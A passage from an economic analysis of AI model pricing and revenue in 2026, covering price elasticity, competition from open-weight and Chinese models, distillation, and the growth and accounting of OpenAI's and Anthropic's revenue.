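That is a lot to conclude from a single product's first month. The US government had limited Fable's rollout in June, and the Financial Times' *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) also mentions data-retention rules, which Mowshowitz also counts as a problem for the model. The same article notes that Opus 5 passed Fable 5 in business spending after its launch in late July. By then Opus 5 was cheaper and scored slightly higher on at least one broad index, so choosing it doesn't show that buyers were willing to give up quality. Opus 4.8's lead in July is better evidence that many buyers will accept a weaker model at a lower price,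 though some of them hadn't switched yet.

More recent data suggests that businesses still pay for strong models. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's newer Astra took 69.5% of October's spending, up from 67.7%. In early September, Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of tokens. If the two measures are comparable, businesses paid roughly two and a half times as much per token for these models as for others.

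Demand for that premium comes from a small group. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue on Ramp, and most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October they spent a median of $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian expects this work to run on cheap, fast models.

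### What happened when prices fell

A price cut pays off only if use grows enough. The invented company needs use to grow sevenfold after a fourfold cut. Economists measure the response with an elasticity, here the logarithm of the factor by which use grows divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price falls. An elasticity of 1 leaves revenue unchanged, and the company needs about 1.4.

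Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the effective price for American businesses at $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced price cuts in the preceding month. Some companies had also made cheaper models the default for their staff, which lowers the average price even if list prices stay the same. Spending per employee among the top 1% of businesses fell 9.7% in August but later recovered, and Ramp cautions that many engineers take holidays that month.

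In October, Kharazian's average price fell 21% and total AI spending rose 1.65%. This implies that token use grew about 29%, for an elasticity of roughly 1.1. At that elasticity, the invented company would earn about $1 billion by cutting its price, far less than the $4.25 billion it would earn by keeping the price unchanged.

OpenRouter's figures for the year are more favorable to price cuts. From early January to late November, the price per token fell 84%, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, an elasticity of about 2.2. At that elasticity, customers would want about 20 quadrillion tokens at $2.50, far more than the hypothetical company could serve, so it should cut its price by less.

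Neither number is a clean estimate. OpenRouter was gaining customers all year, and agents became much more capable, so use would have grown even at constant prices. Much of the fall in price also came from changes in what customers bought. The average price for software that OpenRouter classifies as agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in November, while the price for more direct use fell from $0.82 to $0.41. Most of what agents send is cached input, which costs customers about an eighth as much as new input. Agent users also switched to cheaper open-weight models.

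The two sources agree about the most recent months. OpenRouter says weekly spending has lagged the growth in tokens since early October, and Kharazian found token spending up only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic that month. If this lasts, further price cuts will mostly transfer money from developers to customers. But seasonal dips and a few large customers can easily distort a single month's figures.

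### Why developers do both

Large developers use efficiency gains both to build larger models and to lower costs. Each sells a family of models, with a strong, expensive one at the top and smaller ones below. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, and its GPT-6 family includes Astra, Sol and Luna. This lets a developer charge a bank's engineers high prices for the hardest work while selling cheap tokens to a company that sorts emails. But a middle model can become good enough to draw customers away from the top one, as Opus 5 did with Fable 5.

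Research on the top model can also lower the cost of a developer's other models, through distillation or by revealing which methods work, so it would be unfair to charge all of Fable's development cost to its 6% share of tokens sold. Other models don't always benefit this way, though. Amodei says that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Routing applies the same idea to each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Since August 2026, the data company Databricks has offered its customers a feature that selects a model for each coding task. OpenAI saves money when a small model answers a flat-fee subscriber's easy question, but when a customer's own software sends work to a cheaper model, the developer of the expensive one loses a sale.

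OpenAI chose efficiency with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this to pressure to release quickly and to reinforcement learning, which was still cheap and added more capability per dollar than a bigger pre-training run. GPT-5 was also cheap enough to offer to ChatGPT's huge number of free users.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute again. Later releases fit that expectation. Anthropic added Fable above Opus at twice the price, and OpenAI added Astra to its range. Both companies also kept improving their cheaper tiers. In the summer of 2026, those tiers improved faster than some customers' willingness to pay for the top tier grew.

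Google has competed on cost as well as capability. Artificial Analysis ranked its Gemini 4 Neon third overall in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon performed in line with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. This limits what Anthropic can charge, since customers who value only coding results have little reason to pay twice as much.

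### When each choice pays

The value of a stronger model depends partly on how much the old one's price would fall. The next table applies two yearly price declines, Zhu's 40% and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, to the invented company, assuming it sells one quadrillion tokens over the year.

| Price of the unchanged model over a year | Average price | Result if the company keeps that model | Price at which a stronger model does as well |
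|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $10 | $10.00 | +$4.3 billion | $18.25 |
| Falls 40% | $7.83 | +$2.1 billion | $16.08 |
| Falls 13-fold | $3.60 | −$2.2 billion | $11.85 |

A company that expects the slower price decline needs customers to pay about 60% more than the old price for the stronger model. If it expects the faster decline, 19% more is enough, and after about ten months the unchanged model would sell for less than the $1.25 it costs to serve.

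Even then, a company that builds a stronger model but only holds its price at $10 loses $4 billion in the first year, compared with $2.2 billion if it doesn't build one. Matching rivals without earning a premium therefore makes sense only because a company that didn't keep up would have little left to sell in later years. Survival is the best argument for scaling, but it doesn't assure a profit.

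The premium also has to last long enough to recover the extra research cost. Compared with keeping the old model at a steady $10, the stronger one costs an extra $4.5 billion in R&D compute and $3.75 more per million tokens to serve. The company recovers the extra research cost in about nine months if it can charge double, but needs three and a half years at a 50% premium. Fable 5 did sell at twice the price, but Opus 5 caught up with it within weeks. These payback times also assume that every customer pays the premium. If only 6% of tokens sold at the doubled price, recovery would take twelve years, unless the research also improved the cheaper models.

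Rivals catch up faster when they can see an improvement. If a company finds a cheaper way to serve its models but keeps its prices the same, outsiders can't easily tell, so a secret serving method can protect its margin for some time, whereas a stronger model is sold publicly and rivals can train imitations on its outputs. Published methods spread fastest. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon after their release, and when every company has the same method, competition passes most of the gain to customers.

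Customers may also find it easy to leave. In October 2026, 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least half of those paying for AI paid both. Moving work from one to the other may take little more than a change of settings, which makes it hard for a developer to charge a premium for long and means it can lose revenue if it falls behind.

A shortage of chips can override all of this. If the invented company has customers waiting to buy at $10 per million tokens, the $4.5 billion of computing it would spend on a stronger model could instead serve 3.6 quadrillion tokens and bring in $36 billion. A developer in that position should serve its customers first. Anthropic's cuts to usage quotas at peak hours suggest that some demand went unmet in 2026, but the nearly flat spending in October suggests that unmet demand at full price is much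 smaller than the example assumes.

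## How open-weight models limit prices

A customer who switches from Anthropic to OpenAI still pays a company that has to recover the cost of developing its models. Companies that run open-weight models usually didn't build them, so their prices only have to cover inference, some overhead and a small profit.

### From released weights to a price war

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company with enough chips can serve it. These hosts all sell the same model, so customers have little reason to pay one much more than another. Hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model.

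The invented company spends $5 to serve a million tokens, or $14 once it counts research, staff and overhead. If it published its weights, an equally efficient host with few other costs could charge $6 and make a profit.

*国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张, 2026) uses an Epoch AI report to describe how Z.ai lost traffic to other hosts after releasing a model's weights. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at a promotional half price and released the weights. Other hosts were selling the model within hours. There were 12 of them a day later and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Z.ai's daily volume fell 70%, even though total use of the model rose 17%.

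Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives an even smaller share, only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

The price doesn't always settle at the cost of inference. Some hosts spend heavily to win customers. SiliconFlow, a Chinese host, spent 24% more on marketing in 2025 than it earned in revenue, according to Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?*. The cost can also rise. In March, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent raised their cloud computing prices by about 30% in ten days.

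A closed developer can therefore charge more than the hosts only if it offers something they can't match, such as a more capable model, more reliable service or better tools. Hosts can be less reliable because a bug or poor configuration can make their copy of a model slightly worse than the original, and customers may not notice.

### What a buyer will pay for a better model

A buyer cares about the cost of a finished task, which includes failed attempts and the work of checking each one:

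cost per finished task = (price per attempt + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Suppose a closed model costs users $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open one costs $0.40 and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of checking an attempt | Closed model, per finished task | Open model, per finished task | Highest price the closed model could charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.33 | $0.67 | $0.60 |
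| $1 | $4.44 | $2.33 | $1.10 |
| $4.80 | $8.67 | $8.67 | $3.00 |
| $20 | $25.56 | $34.00 | $10.60 |

The open model is cheaper for the buyer when checking a result costs less than $4.80, or about three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The last column gives the closed model's price per attempt at which the two models cost the buyer the same. The closed developer can charge at most $0.60 when software can check the result for almost nothing, as with extracting dates from invoices, and at most $10.60 when a person has to spend 12 minutes reading the output.

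A better open model lowers the price limit much more than a cheaper one does. Halving the open model's price to $0.20 would lower the limit from $10.60 to $10.30, while raising its success rate to 80% would lower the limit to $2.95.

The formula makes the weaker model look better than it is. It assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails a hard task will often fail it again. It also assumes that checking catches every mistake, but a missed mistake can cost far more than the task.

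### How far behind open models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones range from about three to ten months, depending mostly on the test. Epoch AI (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

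*How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, measured the lag differently, using 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, the post estimates a current lag of 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions.

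The difference suggests that some open developers train on public test questions, or at least tailor their training to them. If so, the private figure is closer to what a business would experience. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. However, some scores came from the developers themselves. Testers also often run open models on outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting could make those models look worse on private tests.

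The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a longer lag, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two estimates from autumn 2026, a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills and one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

The most serious challenge to these figures came in July 2026 from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot's own benchmarks ranked Kimi K3 among the top three models, and the independent site Arena.AI ranked it first, according to Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026). Amodei had not expected a Chinese developer to come this close for at least another six months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI,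 2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), K3 and GLM 5.3, unlike R1, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

Open-weight models' lag of four to ten months is uncomfortably close to the time a flagship model needs to pay for itself, which was about ten months for GPT-5.

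The price gap is much wider than the capability gap. Prices are list prices per million output tokens from summer 2026, and the price for GLM-5.3-Flash comes from Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Fable 5's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | 1 |
| Opus 5 | Closed | $25 | 2 |
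| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.50 | 100 |

The models also differ in size and in how many tokens they need for a task, so the gap per finished task is probably smaller. The gap can still change quickly. V4 Pro's $0.87 is a quarter of the $3.48 that independent hosts typically charged in May, and DeepSeek has announced a permanent 75% price cut.

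### How much people use them

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech found that closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. That share is surprising because open models performed about 90% as well when they came out, soon made up much of the remaining gap and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan.

If performance means success rate, the buyer's formula favors an open model that succeeds 81% of the time and costs $0.39 over the $3 closed model, unless checking costs more than about $23. Nagle and Yue concluded that price and capability couldn't explain why customers stayed with closed models. They suggested that the reasons were switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information about the alternatives. But the gap between public and private tests suggests that benchmark scores may overstate how well open models do real work, so some of those customers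 may have chosen sensibly.

Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a mid-2026 snapshot. By November their share was about three quarters. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the platform's nine most used models in the week to November 22 were Chinese, and that those six processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens. A year earlier, the whole platform had processed about 7 trillion tokens in a week.

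These figures exaggerate the popularity of open models. OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, which excludes ChatGPT, AI developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms and companies' own servers. It also attracts software developers who can compare prices and switch models by changing a line of code, and they are the most likely to pick the cheapest one.

The shift has been slower among larger companies. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that open models' share of the tokens used by businesses rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. These figures imply that closed tokens went from costing about twice as much as open ones to more than five times as much. On OpenRouter, where closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending for a quarter of the tokens, closed tokens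 cost about nine times as much.

Ramp's customers are also moving slowly toward open models. In July, 6.1% of those that paid for AI were paying for a platform that hosts open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

Companies have mostly switched to cheaper models for simpler work. DoorDash gives Kimi what its technology chief calls "lower-level work", and Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. A congressional investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models may slow the change. Airbnb, one of those companies, says it runs only a few such models, all through approved US providers.

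### Why companies give models away

A developer that publishes a model loses a lot of sales, as Z.ai found. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to measure whether publishing is profitable. It uses an economic model in which developers choose how open to make their models and other companies choose which models to build on, fitted to data from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. The immediate benefits of openness came to less than half of its costs, so developers must be expecting later gains.

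Releasing open models helps cloud companies sell more computing. Alibaba's Qwen models are free, but customers who run them on its servers still pay for the chips. Nvidia, a chipmaker, has a similar reason to publish its open Nemotron models, since anyone who runs them needs the kind of hardware it sells.

Open models help start-ups build a reputation. A company without a worldwide cloud business can use one to reach foreign developers who would never have signed up for its API, and later charge them for subscriptions or support. Chinese developers are also willing to give up profit to make their models a standard, according to Gordon. American developers give away less. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, but it scored 9 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, a slightly larger gap than the average between open and closed models in early 2026.

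National policy also plays a part in China. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, which advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, which then produce data that rivals can't easily copy. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), judge that government support was a substantial but not the only reason for the success of China's open models, and that this support might not continue. Outsiders can't tell how independent the Chinese companies are. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks it is probably impossible to fully separate private finance from state subsidy.

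Most of these motives don't require the model itself to make money, so a closed developer could wait a long time for its open competitors to stop holding down prices.

### How Chinese developers earn money

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which earn little from them by American standards. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (October 2026) puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

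| Developer | Run-rate revenue, around September 2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |
| **Total** | **$11 billion** | |

The revenue figures come from Epoch AI, as reported by 张. For ByteDance and Alibaba, they mainly cover sales of access to models and exclude other AI business. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated DeepSeek's revenue at half Epoch AI's figure, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The margins also come from Rhodium, as reported in 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). They cover the first half of 2026 for Z.ai and MiniMax and July for DeepSeek. Rhodium put Anthropic's margin at about 65%.

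Consumer apps have large audiences but earn very little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.77 million people paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. MiniMax's API and business services had a gross margin of 69.4% in the same period.

API sales made up 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026, and their gross margin rose to 24.6% from slightly below zero a year earlier. That is still surprisingly low, given that Z.ai had raised its API prices three times during the year and cut the cost of serving a token by about 80%. Competition from other hosts is probably part of the reason. DeepSeek's newest models, by contrast, have an estimated API margin of 70–80%.

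In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from custom systems that it installed for governments, state companies and banks, at a gross margin of about 49%. Their share of revenue fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Z.ai chose to cut back on these systems because each one needed its own delivery and maintenance, so costs rose with sales.

Income from cloud services and advertising gives Alibaba and ByteDance an advantage over the start-ups. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* reports that vendors in China earn more from cloud platforms, projects and computing use than from subscriptions.

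Licensing could change the economics of open models the most. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a license that requires companies to negotiate a commercial agreement if they sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. At 30%, a host that could otherwise break even at $10 per million tokens would have to charge about $14.30, and the extra would help pay for Moonshot's research. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright covers model weights, so Moonshot may not be able to enforce the license.

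Chinese developers have also begun to charge more. MiniMax doubled its API prices in 2026, and Kimi K3 cost more than three times as much as its predecessor. Z.ai reported that use of its platform had grown more than 40-fold by the end of August despite its price increases. Customers may have accepted the higher prices because chips were scarce. Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University cautions in 李's article that Z.ai will have proved its pricing power only if customers stay once computing is plentiful.

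Until then, investors are paying for much of the research. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, about six times their combined run-rate revenue. Rhodium Group expects further expansion to depend on the stock market (*Examining China's AI Financing*, 2026). If this funding stopped, the models already published would remain free, but they would become outdated, and closed developers would have more time to charge a premium for each new model.

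### Copying through distillation

Developers use distillation to make small versions of their own models, but it also works on a competitor's. A trailing developer sends many prompts to a leading model through its API, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still has to pre-train a model first, but it skips much of the costly search for methods and examples that produce good behavior.

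Buying a model's answers costs much less than doing research. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each had contained 2,000 output tokens at $25 per million tokens, together they would have cost $650,000, less than 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Artzi writes that if such claims are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking" on closed developers' spending.

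This shortens the time the leading developer has to recover the cost of a model. Selling access to a model also gives rivals the material they need to imitate it. The developer can hide the model's reasoning tokens, ban suspicious accounts or delay the release, but it loses sales for each month of delay.

Distillation may be getting harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* points out that followers could once train on a model's complete answers. With coding agents, the most valuable parts are the environments in which the agent practiced and the prompts that set its tasks, and developers can keep both private. The growing lag since early 2025 fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips. The available data can't distinguish between the two.

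### Who forced the price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced price cuts in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47% at the same level of use.

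Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have caused this. Some of the $600 million probably has other causes, because large customers normally negotiate discounts as they buy more, and Anthropic could afford to charge less for a new version that cost less to run.

The buyer's formula helps separate the effects of open and closed competitors on price. For example, a second closed model might succeed 88% of the time and cost $2. If checking is free, this rival limits the first closed model's price to $2.05, but the open model limits it to $0.60. If checking costs $20, the closed rival limits the price to $2.50 and the open model limits it to $10.60. The open model sets the lower limit when checking costs less than about $3, and the closed rival sets it when checking costs more.

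Business spending in 2026 fits that pattern. Open models received 4% of business spending on AI models and were used mostly for routine work, while the strongest closed models kept well over half of the spending on Ramp. Closed rivals also caught up sooner than open models, which need four to ten months. Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 a little more than three months after GPT-5's release, and Opus 5 matched Fable 5 within weeks at half the price. For the most expensive work, competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably did more than open models to hold down prices.

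The timing of releases can't settle whether open models limit prices, because Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3 came out but must have been preparing the launch for much longer. Spending shares may also understate the influence of open models, since a customer that wins a discount from Anthropic by threatening to move to Kimi still counts as an Anthropic customer.

Interconnects expects the leading closed developers to become an oligopoly like today's cloud market. If they stopped undercutting each other, open models would still keep routine work cheap but would leave plenty of room for higher prices on work that is expensive to check. In the example, the closed developer could more than triple its $3 price before a buyer with a $20 checking cost did better with the open model.

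## How fast revenue has grown

Revenue has kept growing as prices have fallen. Anthropic's revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, despite its price cuts. Both leading developers have grown faster than almost any earlier company of their size. How much faster depends on whether the figure is revenue already earned or a run rate, and on whose sales it includes.

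### Revenue already earned

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and earned $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI, which started earlier, made $28 million in 2022, a year that included ChatGPT's first month. Its audited revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI earned almost ten times as much as Anthropic in 2024 but less than three times as much in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was reporting more revenue than OpenAI.

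Anthropic's quarterly figures below come from its prospectus, with a few calculated by subtracting one reported figure from another. OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so its latest figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relies on one anonymous source. The two earlier OpenAI figures are calculated from the growth rates in that article.

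| Quarter | Anthropic, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Dollars added, $ billion | OpenAI, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | – | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% | 0.41 | – |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 0.60 | about 3.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | 0.66 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | 2.69 | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.82 | about 6.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 5.40 | about 10 |

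Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, but it was also close to 47% in the last quarter of 2025, just before the company's fastest half-year. A company that grew 47% every quarter would multiply its revenue 4.6 times in a year. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the drop to 47% was also the first time Anthropic added less revenue in a quarter than in the one before.

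### Run rates

Most headlines use run rates, which are more current than quarterly revenue. You and Bye combined the two companies' run rates, partly because Anthropic's growth alone looks exaggerated for the period when it was catching up with a larger rival. In the table, OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are the combined figures minus Anthropic's. The last row adds Anthropic's disclosed figure to OpenAI's reported one.

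| Date | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Combined, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of October 2026 | 50 | 81 | 131 |

The two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Between January and August 2026 it grew at a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold a year. You and Bye add that growth may already have been slowing during 2026, because the run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in press reports are uncertain.

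The slowdown is clearer with the autumn figures. The combined run rate rose about 25% between August and the end of October. Annualized, that is 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold growth, depending on which summer date the August figure describes. This is roughly the pace of 2024, from a base about fifty times as large.

Epoch AI had earlier calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since first reaching a $1 billion run rate, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of 2026. Anthropic did so, according to the reported figures. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic's growth might be slowing, because it had dropped to sevenfold a year since July 2025. Instead, growth sped up, and Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026.

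### Why one month times twelve misleads

A developer's run rate, one month's revenue multiplied by 12, can rise and fall while the underlying business stays the same size. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of tokens in a normal month. In October one customer spends an extra $300 million on a one-off project to rewrite its old software. The run rate rises to $15.6 billion, although the company will sell about $12 billion over the next year. In December offices close, use drops by a fifth, and the run rate falls to $9.6 billion.

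Growth also distorts the run rate. If monthly sales are $1 billion in January and grow 10% a month, January's run rate is $12 billion, but revenue for the year is $21.4 billion. December's run rate is $34.2 billion, 60% more than that year's revenue. Similarly, Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, twice its revenue for that year and about a quarter of its revenue over the following nine months.

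Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the usage fees of the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). An extra $100 million of one-off use in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, compared with the $81 billion run rate at the end of October. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is based on average revenue from July to September and the second is based on October.

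The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later cuts off. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue, or about $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of use, but OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune.

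### Whose sales count

When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic books everything the customer pays as revenue and records Amazon's cut as a cost. You and Bye note that OpenAI books only the share it receives from the cloud company. Accountants call the first approach reporting gross revenue and the second reporting net revenue.

For example, if a customer pays $100 through a cloud platform, the platform keeps $20 and the tokens cost the developer $40 to produce, the developer reports $100 of revenue and a 40% margin on a gross basis, or $80 of revenue and a 50% margin on a net basis. Gross accounting gives higher revenue and a lower margin, although the developer makes $40 either way.

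This difference explains most of the gap between two figures reported for OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026. In September, the press widely reported $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the real figure was about $50 billion. According to its sources, the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the lower one didn't mean that OpenAI had lost customers.

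If that account is right, the missing $20 billion is the part of partners' sales that OpenAI doesn't book. Partners would be selling $25 billion of OpenAI's models a year if OpenAI receives a fifth of the money, or $40 billion if it receives half.

Using $70 billion for OpenAI instead of $50 billion also changes the ranking. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, which is about 40% above the lower figure but level with the higher one. The $70 billion is a rough number that OpenAI has never explained, so I wouldn't rely on the exact comparison, but Anthropic's lead was probably much smaller than the published figures suggest. The combined totals in the table have a related problem, because they add a gross figure to a net one.

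### Who pays

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. It has no advertising income. Subtracting first-half subscription revenue leaves about $3.7 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined, so subscriptions have kept up with usage fees.

Most of the money comes from a small share of customers. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, more than 1,900 paid at least $1 million and about 250 paid $10 million. A year earlier, just over 950 had paid at least $100,000. According to Sacra, the 11,900 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each on average.

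Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, and none provided more than 10%. In the third quarter, the five largest provided 21%. If these are the same five companies, they provided about 29% in the first half, and they spent about three quarters as much in the third quarter as in the whole first half. Anthropic's other customers spent more in the third quarter than in the first half, so the company is becoming less dependent on a few buyers.

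Few of these customers have committed to staying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of signed contracts for services it had not yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion in June but still less than one quarter's sales. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounted tokens to companies that accept multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

OpenAI discloses much less about its customers. ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August, and advertising makes up about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that OpenAI's run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter. If total revenue grew by about half that quarter and no other source of revenue shrank, business customers provided at most about half of it at the start and at most about two thirds at the end.

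Neither company publishes the revenue from its coding agents. The best public indication is the large share of engineering teams in Ramp's spending data. Coding agents drove the acceleration of 2026, according to You and Bye, who think the agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

### Why growth slowed in the second half of 2026

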